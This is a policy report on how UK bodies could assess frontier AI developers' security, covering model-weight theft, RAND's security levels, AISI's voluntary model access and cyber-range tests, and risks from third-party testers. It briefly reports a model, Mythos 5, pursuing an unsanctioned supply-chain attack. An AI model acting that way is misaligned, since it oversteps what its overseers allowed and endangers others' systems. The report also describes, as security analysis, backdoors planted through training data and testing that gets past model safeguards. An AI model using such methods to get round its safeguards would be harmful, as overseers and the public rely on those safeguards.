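# UK proposals for the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute to assess frontier AI developers' security

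## What it means for a government to test an AI developer's security

Frontier developers, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold files that a hostile state might want to copy or corrupt. Two British government bodies do work relevant to this danger. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the country's technical authority on cyber security. The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research body that tests AI models. Neither has published a scheme for routinely inspecting developers' defences. Proposals to fill this gap range from voluntary audits to a tester with legal powers.

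### Model weights, and why a state would want them

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous quantity of data, so that they encode what the model can do. They take up a few terabytes or more, which can fit on drives that a person could carry. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with a finished model. Those models are now old, but the argument depends only on the gap between training and running costs. A thief would also need the model's architecture,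 the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

A state that steals a model probably cares less about saving money than about using the model without supervision. A company that sells access to a model can refuse requests, keep logs and cut off a customer, but it can't do this to someone running a stolen copy. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds a motive that grows as models improve: a model able to automate AI research would help its holder build the next one, so a rival state has reason to acquire it or to stop anyone else from having it.

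That last possibility, sabotage, requires no theft. An attacker who can alter training data might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it. A government department that relied on the model would then be at risk. RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excludes tampering, so it is not a general measure of how secure a developer is.

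### Three activities that share a word

When a minister or company says that someone has tested an AI system's "security", they may mean any of three different kinds of test.

Model evaluation measures what a model can do, or what a user can make it do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software or guiding a novice through a step in making a pathogen. In safeguard testing, testers try to get past the protections around the model: its trained refusals, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of accounts. Developer security assessment examines the company's networks, premises, staff and suppliers to find out whether an intruder or a dishonest employee could reach the model's weights and take or change them.

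Suppose that a company has trained a model that is good at hacking. Government evaluators measure this skill, and their result roughly matches the company's own estimate. A second team tests the model's safeguards for some weeks and fails to get it to attack a real target. But months earlier, an engineer copied the weights to a poorly protected server to track down a fault, and forgot to delete them. An intruder who finds that server gets a model with all its hacking skill. The company's filters won't stop him because they run on the company's machines, and he can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. Both teams' results were correct, but neither team had any reason to look at the server.

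RAND describes this weakness, where an additional, less secure copy of the weights leaves them exposed however thorough the protection is everywhere else. The report lists it among 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Some are cheap; for example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Defending against one category does not protect against the others, so an assessor cannot inspect the network and infer that the recruitment process is sound.

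Without an independent assessment, outsiders cannot tell whose account of a developer's security to believe, as a dispute in 2026 shows. According to UA.News' *Britain to strengthen cyber defences and urge AI companies to improve safety*, which summarises a Guardian report, AISI's former chief scientist Geoffrey Irving feared that hostile states could steal unreleased models and that developers' protections could not prevent it. He pointed to an incident at OpenAI, where outside researchers in the company's ethical hacking programme had reported access to a potentially broad range of information. OpenAI replied that it protects its models in several layers, with encryption and continuous monitoring. Both could be right, since the researchers could have had access to a good deal of company information without having access to model weights. But OpenAI's description of its protections does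 not show that they work.

### RAND's five security levels

An assessor also needs to decide which attackers a developer should be secure against. The most widely discussed scale for this is RAND's, which runs from SL1 to SL5. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, estimated which of the 38 routes each class could use, and then listed the measures that would probably stop that class. Each level includes the measures in the levels below it.

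| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers running untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, compulsory external reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, an elite outside team of mock attackers |
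| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on data output built into hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Up to SL3, a company can meet many of the requirements by applying good commercial practice everywhere, without exceptions. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. SL4 includes a limit on output from the weight store, for example. If a physical device capped that link at one megabyte a second, a thief who had beaten every other control would still need eleven and a half days to remove one terabyte, and someone might notice. (These numbers are illustrative;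 RAND fixes no rate.) SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working on it, and for mock attackers with experience of intelligence agencies. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to resist.

SL5 requires stricter measures than the other levels, but RAND defines it more cautiously. A system at any other level "can likely thwart" the attacker, while an SL5 system is one that someone "could plausibly" claim meets that standard. SL5 requires the company to keep the weights on a network isolated from the outside world, except when the model is serving users. The company must also make its own software and hardware or get them from an extremely reliable supplier. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would likely require help from the national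 security community.

An official assessment can put a fair amount of weight on the lower levels of such a scale. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed in principle about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So an inspector who certified a company at SL4, the level where a government's interest begins, would be using a list that some specialists think excessive and others think futile. RAND itself presented the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

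Work since 2024 has extended the scale more than revised it. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 of March 2026, comes from a non-profit task force that began work in March 2025 with engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It defines the SL5 threat more fully, as operations equal to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion. It covers the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, so it also addresses sabotage. The design puts all development work on an isolated network containing "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and signed code may run. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgments include security chiefs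 from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

The draft borrows the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but it has the company's own chief security officer or a site manager accredit the building, so the developer certifies itself. The draft also lists as an open question whether private vetting of staff can be good enough or whether a government must take part.

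*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that only government has the authorities and capabilities that SL5 requires, and that a private firm will underinvest because it pays for each extra layer while society gets the benefit. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first-named author on the 2024 report, proposes a national effort in the United States. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to the know-how behind the models, with 44 routes of attack and five levels of its own. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation, and an inspection that covered only weights would miss it.

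### What the NCSC and AISI bring to the task

Interviewees from the national security world told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, anyone who judges a company's defences by publicly known attacks will underestimate what state attackers can do. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its specialists can probably draw on secret intelligence about how foreign states break into networks. A private auditor can use that intelligence only if the government shares it.

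AISI has a different advantage. Its staff are mainly researchers, and they see models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, described them in 2025 as a team of scientists who evaluate serious risks to the public. When the government founded the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave a reason for doing such work inside the state: evaluations that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments can access. For example, a tester cannot judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon without knowing what real help would be. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 budget.

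But both advantages concern what the tester knows about attackers and weapons, and neither gives it a right to see anything at the company. A private auditor with a contract may well read network diagrams, personnel procedures and incident logs that no official has seen, because the client has agreed to show them. The founding paper said that AISI is not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. The NCSC's public work on frontier AI includes advice to possible victims. The summary of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns of a changed "risk calculus for all organisations" because of what models can do to everyone else's networks.

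### The new name of February 2025

The institute now has "security" in its title, but the record of the renaming doesn't show that anyone gave it the job of checking companies' security.

Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle made the same case to both Houses ten days later in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025).

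He added a criminal misuse team to work jointly with the Home Office. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. He also promised closer work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's science organisation), the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and the national security community, including by drawing on the NCSC's expertise. In the Munich release, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic, which it described in terms of public services and scientific research.

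The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Kyle told Parliament that other parts of his department dealt with such questions. He said in the Munich release, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," and his statement to Parliament presented the priorities as the ones the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 founding paper, in which the department named societal impacts as one of four priorities for early evaluations. Under that heading it listed biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy. The remit therefore shrank on paper, though Kyle may have been right about the practice if the staff had never done much of that work.

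The 2023 paper came closer to addressing companies' defences than anything Kyle announced. It listed "the adequacy of cybersecurity measures" among the properties of AI systems that the institute would evaluate, and mentioned insecure model weights as one way in which determined people get round safeguards. It also foresaw realistic attacks on full AI systems. Those passages could be read as a mandate to assess developers' security, although they concern AI systems throughout, not the firms that keep them. Neither the phrase about cybersecurity measures nor the one about insecure weights appears in the Munich release or the statement to Parliament. Both texts focus on harm that people might do with AI, and the statement adds that risks may also come from the models themselves. The statement promises tests of models, "open or closed", wherever they come from. Weights that anyone may download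 are not secret, so a programme that treats open and closed models alike cannot be mainly about theft.

The AI Security Institute's new name did not give it a duty to examine developers' own security, nor did it forbid such work. A speech and a written statement could not have obliged a company to grant access, whatever they contained.

### Who answers for what since July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run both AISI and cyber policy. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector, according to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July). A new AI Taskforce sits at the centre of government alongside the prime minister's staff. Jade Leung is both AISI's Vice-Chair and the Taskforce's security adviser,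 according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October, AISI's website still described it as a directorate of the abolished department.

The fact sheet doesn't mention cyber policy, but The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reported that it had instead passed to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and SC Media UK confirmed this. DCMS also took over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the government's main cyber legislation, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The fact sheet lists no change to the NCSC, which remains part of GCHQ.

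The Record observed that the split separated AI security work from the cyber brief for the first time, and industry figures complained that it threw away the old department's main strength. The complaint has some force for the assessment of developers. GCHQ has the expertise in how states attack networks, the Cabinet Office has the expertise in the models, and the department in charge of the Bill is also responsible for renewing the BBC's charter. These bodies can still cooperate, and the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and DCMS jointly issued the press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* on 12 October 2026. But because of the split, a decision to inspect a developer would need agreement between bodies that answer to different ministers.

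## The AI Security Institute's voluntary access to frontier models

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and that giving it one would take legislation. AISI still came to test advanced models routinely, and the weakness of this arrangement became a public problem only after three years. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American companies to keep their new models from British testers.

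### What the companies have agreed to

In June 2023, before the institute was founded, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had promised to share. It also warned that, without a legal framework, the companies might influence how the government approached the safety of their products.

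The promise has since become the voluntary agreements under which AISI sees models before release. Official descriptions of these agreements tend to cover their purposes more than their terms. When announcing its agreement with Anthropic, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published a company statement promising to work with AISI "to research and evaluate AI capabilities in order to ensure secure deployment". That sentence does not specify a testing period, depth of access or penalty. Google DeepMind has a separate agreement with the government.

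AISI tests only selected models. In its first year, it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models then available, because it expected to learn most from those. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

For some of this work, the companies give AISI much more access than a customer would get. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing "in-depth model access", including non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a filter works can target its likely weak points instead of spending the testing period guessing. AISI has also run models with their safeguards switched off, which shows what a model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, or had removed them after stealing the weights.

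According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI uses its findings in its day-to-day dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, and the findings help companies make decisions about deployment. But a developer can still release a model after AISI tells it that a safeguard failed.

### What AISI publishes about its tests

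AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their safeguards. Its specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to deliberately make AI systems fail, look for flaws, which the companies then fix. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also took part.

AISI's own post on this collaboration contains no count of the flaws, no description of an attack and no measure of whether the repairs held. It leaves those details to posts by the two companies. Withholding them is reasonable, since anyone could use a published method of defeating a live filter until the company fixed the flaw. But the public therefore learns about the test mainly from the company whose product was tested. This problem would be worse for an assessment of a company's own network, because publishing a vulnerability there might help someone steal the model weights.

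AISI publishes much more about what models can do. It released the results of its Zero Energy test on 1 December 2026. The test measures capability, not safeguards, but it is the best recent example of AISI's methods and the part of its work that comes closest to addressing a company's security.

Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has three separate domains for managing accounts and permissions, for the corporate side, administrators, and research and development. Its defences include a dedicated workstation for privileged work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for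 intrusion. AISI did not plant a weakness for the attacker to find, although many such exercises include one.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the network. Its only objective was to gain administrative control of the research domain by recovering a scrambled form of the chief administrator's password, and AISI gave it no hints about how. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for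 a single fast run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

Limitations in the simulation make these results somewhat less conclusive. The simulated company had no security team watching for intruders. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and entirely on-premises, which is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services. A misconfigured router also let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could skip a stage of the attack that AISI had meant them to complete. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI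 called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

Specialists worked on this network for months, and the NCSC helped review its design, but the router mistake still accidentally left a security hole. A real developer's network is much larger and changes constantly. An assessor who reviewed only its plans could miss a similar error, which the models these companies now produce can exploit for a few hundred dollars.

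A fictional firm guarding valuable research has much in common with a frontier developer, so AISI and the NCSC have in effect rehearsed part of a developer security assessment. But no known AISI publication reports on a real developer's internal network or how it stores its weights. The closest in subject is *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026. In it, the institute argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage them. It proposes to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A company could agree with every recommendation without anyone from outside checking its security.

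### Every tester is another way in

A developer that gives a tester access to its systems also exposes them to anyone who has compromised the tester. The Meta leak that RAND cited is a loose precedent. In February 2023 the company distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

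In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to work out how a company can admit testers without repeating that. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, after three workshops and other consultations with a total of 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers working on closed models, but not government regulators. AISI is neither private nor a regulator, so the framework doesn't directly cover it. Applying it to AISI still seems reasonable, because an intruder who wanted a model would care about the tester's access, not the tester's employer.

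Hurel and colleagues borrow a scale with three levels of access. At AL1, or "black-box" access, the tester can send prompts and read the replies, but has only basic documentation. At AL2, or "grey-box" access, the tester also sees some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next piece of text, and may be able to fine-tune it (train it further on data they choose). At AL3, or "white-box" access, the tester has full access to the weights, the training data and the company's internal documents, including an account of its security architecture. AISI's description of the access Anthropic and OpenAI gave it would best fit AL2, though this is an inference and the level probably varies between tests.

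The authors then set each kind of access against each kind of harm in a matrix. They rate a pairing high if the access would be a primary means of the attack, medium if it would help appreciably, and low if it would contribute only indirectly. (Their summary counts six kinds of access and their text seven; the matrix has eight rows, because it separates training data from evaluation results.)

| Kind of access | Depth | What the tester can use | Harms rated high |
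|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | AL1–AL2 | Replies, refusals, probabilities | Bypass of safeguards |
| Model internals, reading | AL2–AL3 | Weights, architecture, internal activity | Theft; accidental exposure |
| Model internals, writing | AL2–AL3 | Fine-tuning, changes to weights or safety controls | Tampering; bypass of safeguards; use as a weapon; access that outlasts the job |
| Configuration | AL1–AL2 | Hidden instructions, system settings | None |
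| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Samples, methods, records of training | Reconstruction of the model's capabilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation results | AL1–AL2 | Test findings, known weaknesses | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connections | AL1–AL2 | Code execution, links to outside systems | Access that outlasts the job |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Servers, hardware and network specifications | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the job |

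Permission to change a model's internals is rated the most dangerous kind of access, because a tester's stolen account could then be used for sabotage as well as copying. Every kind of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send prompts might collect enough replies to train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation, and that danger is rated medium. A file of evaluation results contains no weights, but an attacker could learn from it which defences have already failed.

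Two of the harms have little to do with AI. Thieves can steal a tester's login, and an account can stay active after the tester's project ends. The paper cites an attack in August 2025, when attackers stole the digital tokens that Salesloft, a chatbot supplier, used to connect to its customers' Salesforce systems, and used them to take large volumes of data. Attackers could use a tester's credentials in the same way.

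The matrix is based on expert judgement, and the paper describes its ratings as indicative. Some of the attacks are hypothetical, and most of the real incidents it cites happened outside model testing. The matrix is therefore a reasonable checklist for a company deciding what access to grant, but it doesn't show how likely a given tester is to cause a leak.

The remedies are mostly familiar cyber security measures: credentials that expire automatically, hardware keys, session logs, and protected environments from which no one can export the weights. Hurel and colleagues also propose that the developer carry out a compulsory assessment of the evaluator's own "security posture" before granting access. The framework does not provide for the evaluator to inspect the developer, although an evaluator with AL3 access would receive some of the documents needed for such an inspection.

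AISI has had a security incident of its own, caused by a model. On 23 October 2026 it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software or suppliers the target relies on. Hurel and colleagues concentrate on human attackers and error, and largely set aside misbehaviour by the model. Developers deciding whether to trust a tester now have reason to ask about both kinds of risk.

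### The interruption of 2026

Earlier in 2026, before the dispute over AISI, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On its face, that restriction covered British civil servants, but it did not end AISI's work with Anthropic's models, as the October study of Mythos 5 shows.

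In September, AISI did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company made available only to a set of American organisations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. In the passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no reason for the restriction. The letter is consistent with that report, since AISI knew that nobody abroad had the model but may not have known why.

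The claim that the White House was behind such refusals has weaker support. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters report, identifies Politico's sources only as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, and adds that neither the White House nor the companies immediately replied to questions. The administration official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the official described it as the policy for "every new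 frontier model that comes out". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

Three anonymous people, two of them officials of different governments, supported the story, which is fairly good evidence that Washington made a request but weaker evidence of what the request covered or when it began. Mint inferred that Anthropic was complying because Mythos 5.1 had not reached AISI, but de Zoete's letter came before Politico's report, and Anthropic could have had its own reasons. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, although Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI is on record as having missed. Not all access had stopped. De Zoete told the committee that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is consistent with the official's account of the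 policy if an American review came first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. Trump's spokespeople and the two companies again did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave a speech in London and a written statement to the Commons. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government had worked with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned talks at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had gathered AI developers, and at the United Nations in New York. He said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

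"Retain" is a careful word, because ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express noted, and so Narayan could not easily announce its return. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, in which NDTV Profit carries Bloomberg's account, does treat the announcement as the return of lost access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the interval between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. AISI was without Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report, and no public source gives the date when the companies felt free to share again.

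The only model that Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so Gemini is weak evidence of access to those companies' models. The December results are better evidence for OpenAI, because AISI could hardly have run GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled unless OpenAI had cooperated, though this doesn't establish that AISI had the model before release. The institute said it planned to run the same test on other companies' models. Neither the minister's statement nor the December coverage mentions access to a new Anthropic model, so the claim that AISI can again test Anthropic's newest work depends on the Telegraph's report and the minister's general assurance. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he told Bloomberg, "you have to be clear-eyed about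 the permanence of any outcome."

### Staff and money

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's statement. It recruits them at lower salaries than the private sector offers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider these specialists AISI's most critical asset and warn against spreading them too thinly.

The additional £120 million announced on 24 October should help with that. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will pay for research, testing new systems and developing technical standards. It does not say how many years the money will cover, so the annual amount can't be calculated. Some of it will presumably go on replacing tests that models have outgrown, since Zero Energy took five months' work and lasted for one use.

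None of the announced purposes is to inspect developers, and inspections would also need staff with different skills. An expert in making models misbehave may know little about data-centre locks, vetting staff or tracing an intruder through a corporate network. Even to build a fictional company, AISI brought in SpecterOps and the NCSC. The institute could hire or borrow such specialists, but it would have to compete for them with the developers' own security departments.

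Under the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of AI models). That is more than the new money for AISI, which tests the two companies' models. Nothing suggests that the credits have affected any evaluation, but the government has a little more to lose by antagonising the companies if it relies on them to supply one of its laboratories. The Next Web raised a similar worry in 2023.

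### How far goodwill goes

There is a good case for voluntary access, even though it lacks legal force. De Zoete told the committee that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, and the published work partly supports this. A statute could oblige a company to submit a model, but it would be harder to compel the company's engineers to explain where they suspect a weakness, which is the kind of help that comes with non-public tooling and details of safeguards. The European Union has gone further towards obligation, with a code of practice under its AI Act that commits signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues observe that people still disagree about what "sufficient" requires.

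Voluntary access is also quick. OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 within months, and AISI could test both without waiting for Parliament to define a frontier model or for a court to decide what a company must disclose. If AISI began issuing demands, companies might provide only what the law required.

The events of September don't refute any of this, because there is no sign that trust between AISI and the companies had broken down. If the reports are right, the obstacle was a third party with far more power over the companies than Britain has, which goodwill towards AISI could not overcome. The remedy was diplomacy between governments. A British law would not have fully solved the problem either, since a company facing conflicting demands from Washington and London would have to disobey one of them. Proposals for compulsory access have to address that conflict. A law could at least have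 required a company to declare that it was withholding a model and explain why, whereas in September the public had to piece together what had happened from a letter and anonymous briefings.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that AISI should depend less on early access. They propose that it help set requirements for private British firms that evaluate AI, and that UKAS, the national accreditation body, could then certify those firms. AISI would then be useful even when no developer gave it a model to test. The firms would still need permission to test models, however, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that widening AISI's remit would require a political decision.

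De Zoete's defence works reasonably well for AISI's current work. To find out how good AI has become at hacking, the institute can miss one company's model and learn much the same from a rival's model of similar strength. It can't assess developers' security this way, because testing OpenAI's model reveals nothing about how securely Anthropic stores its weights. The reported reason for the American request was that the United States should secure its own systems before sharing new models with allies. That reason applies even more strongly to sharing a map of the network where those models are stored. A developer that refused to show British officials such a map could also cite RUSI's point that every outsider with access is another way in. If the White House was uneasy about AISI using a finished model for a few weeks, it would probably be more uneasy about the NCSC examining the building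 where the model is kept.

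## The Cyber Assessment Framework applied to an AI developer

If British officials gained the right to examine a developer's defences, they could judge them against the NCSC's existing Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). Government departments, hospitals and regulated companies already use it. But no one has to apply it to a frontier developer, and the NCSC wrote it to keep essential services running rather than to protect secret files such as model weights.

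### Objectives, outcomes and grades

The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting security events, and limiting the damage from incidents. It divides these into 14 principles, such as data security and supply chain, and the principles into 41 contributing outcomes, each a statement of something that should be true of the organisation. Outcome B2.c, for instance, is that the organisation closely manages privileged access, which lets an administrator change a system or switch off its controls. The NCSC does not prescribe how to achieve an outcome, and it wants to discourage assessors from treating the assessment as a checklist.

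Every outcome has a table of indicators of good practice, which describe what an assessor would typically find in a well-run or badly run organisation. The table has columns for "not achieved", "achieved" and, for most outcomes, "partially achieved". One indicator from the "not achieved" column is normally enough to fail the outcome, while "achieved" normally requires every indicator in its column. So a company could give each administrator a hardware key and record every session, and still fail B2.c because administrators did some work through a shared account.

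The indicators guide the assessor's judgement but do not replace it, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same evidence. If an indicator doesn't apply, the assessor can accept another measure that meets the same need. The NCSC warns against awarding "partially achieved" for "doing something vaguely relevant"; the organisation must have gained a specific benefit.

Organisations need not score "achieved" on every outcome. UK Government Security's *CAF objectives and components* explains that this would involve cost and effort out of proportion to the risk. A profile sets the grade needed for each outcome. The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework* describes two types. The Basic Profile is the same for every sector and assumes common attacks by people of basic ability. An Enhanced Profile is specific to one sector and assumes attackers with more skill and money. Central government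 has its own two profiles, called Baseline and Enhanced.

The NCSC leaves the choice of target to a "cyber oversight body", which might be a regulator or a government department responsible for a sector. No such body has published a target profile for frontier developers, so an assessor could grade a developer today but would have no official standard to compare the grades with.

### Version 4.0

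The NCSC released version 4.0 of the framework in August 2025. According to HTN's *Four updates to Cyber Assessment Framework focus on AI cyber risks* (2025), the NCSC thought the changes were needed to close a widening gap between the threats to critical services and the country's ability to defend against them. The NCSC added sections on attackers' methods and motives and on secure software development. It also revised its material on monitoring and threat hunting (searching for intruders that automatic alarms have missed) and expanded the coverage of AI-related risk. The number of outcomes rose from 39 to 41.

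Both new sections are useful for assessing an AI developer. To score "achieved" on understanding threats (A2.b), an organisation must work out the steps a "capable and well-resourced" attacker would take to reach a target, and justify a defence at each step. The software outcome (A4.b) covers code the organisation writes as well as code it buys, and the environments used to build and test it. At an AI developer, this would presumably include the model-training code, which a saboteur might want to alter.

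The additions on AI are less helpful. The clearest references to AI are two indicators about "automated decision-making technologies", which require an organisation to restrict what these systems can do and to be able to replicate their decisions. The indicators apply to AI as a tool that an organisation uses, and do not cover the risk that someone might steal it.

Version 4.0 appears to be the latest, but some users have been slow to adopt it. UK Government Security's *GovAssure Independent Assurance Review Report (IARR)* (2026), the template for reports on government systems, still used version 3.2 in January 2026. Local Digital's *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government* said councils were planned to start moving to version 4.0 in September 2026. If officials had used the government's template to report on an AI developer in early 2026, they would have missed both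 new outcomes.

### Who has to use it

The NCSC writes the framework but has no regulatory responsibilities, and it refers regulated organisations to their own regulators for the rules. In practice, many of these organisations have little choice but to use the framework. Health Business' *Cyber Assessment Framework updated in response to growing threat* reports that nearly all UK cyber regulators use it, including to check compliance with the Network and Information Systems Regulations, the existing security law for essential services.

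Government bodies must also use the framework. Under UK Government Security's *Cyber standard*, they "shall" meet the appropriate profile for their critical systems and "should" meet it for all others.

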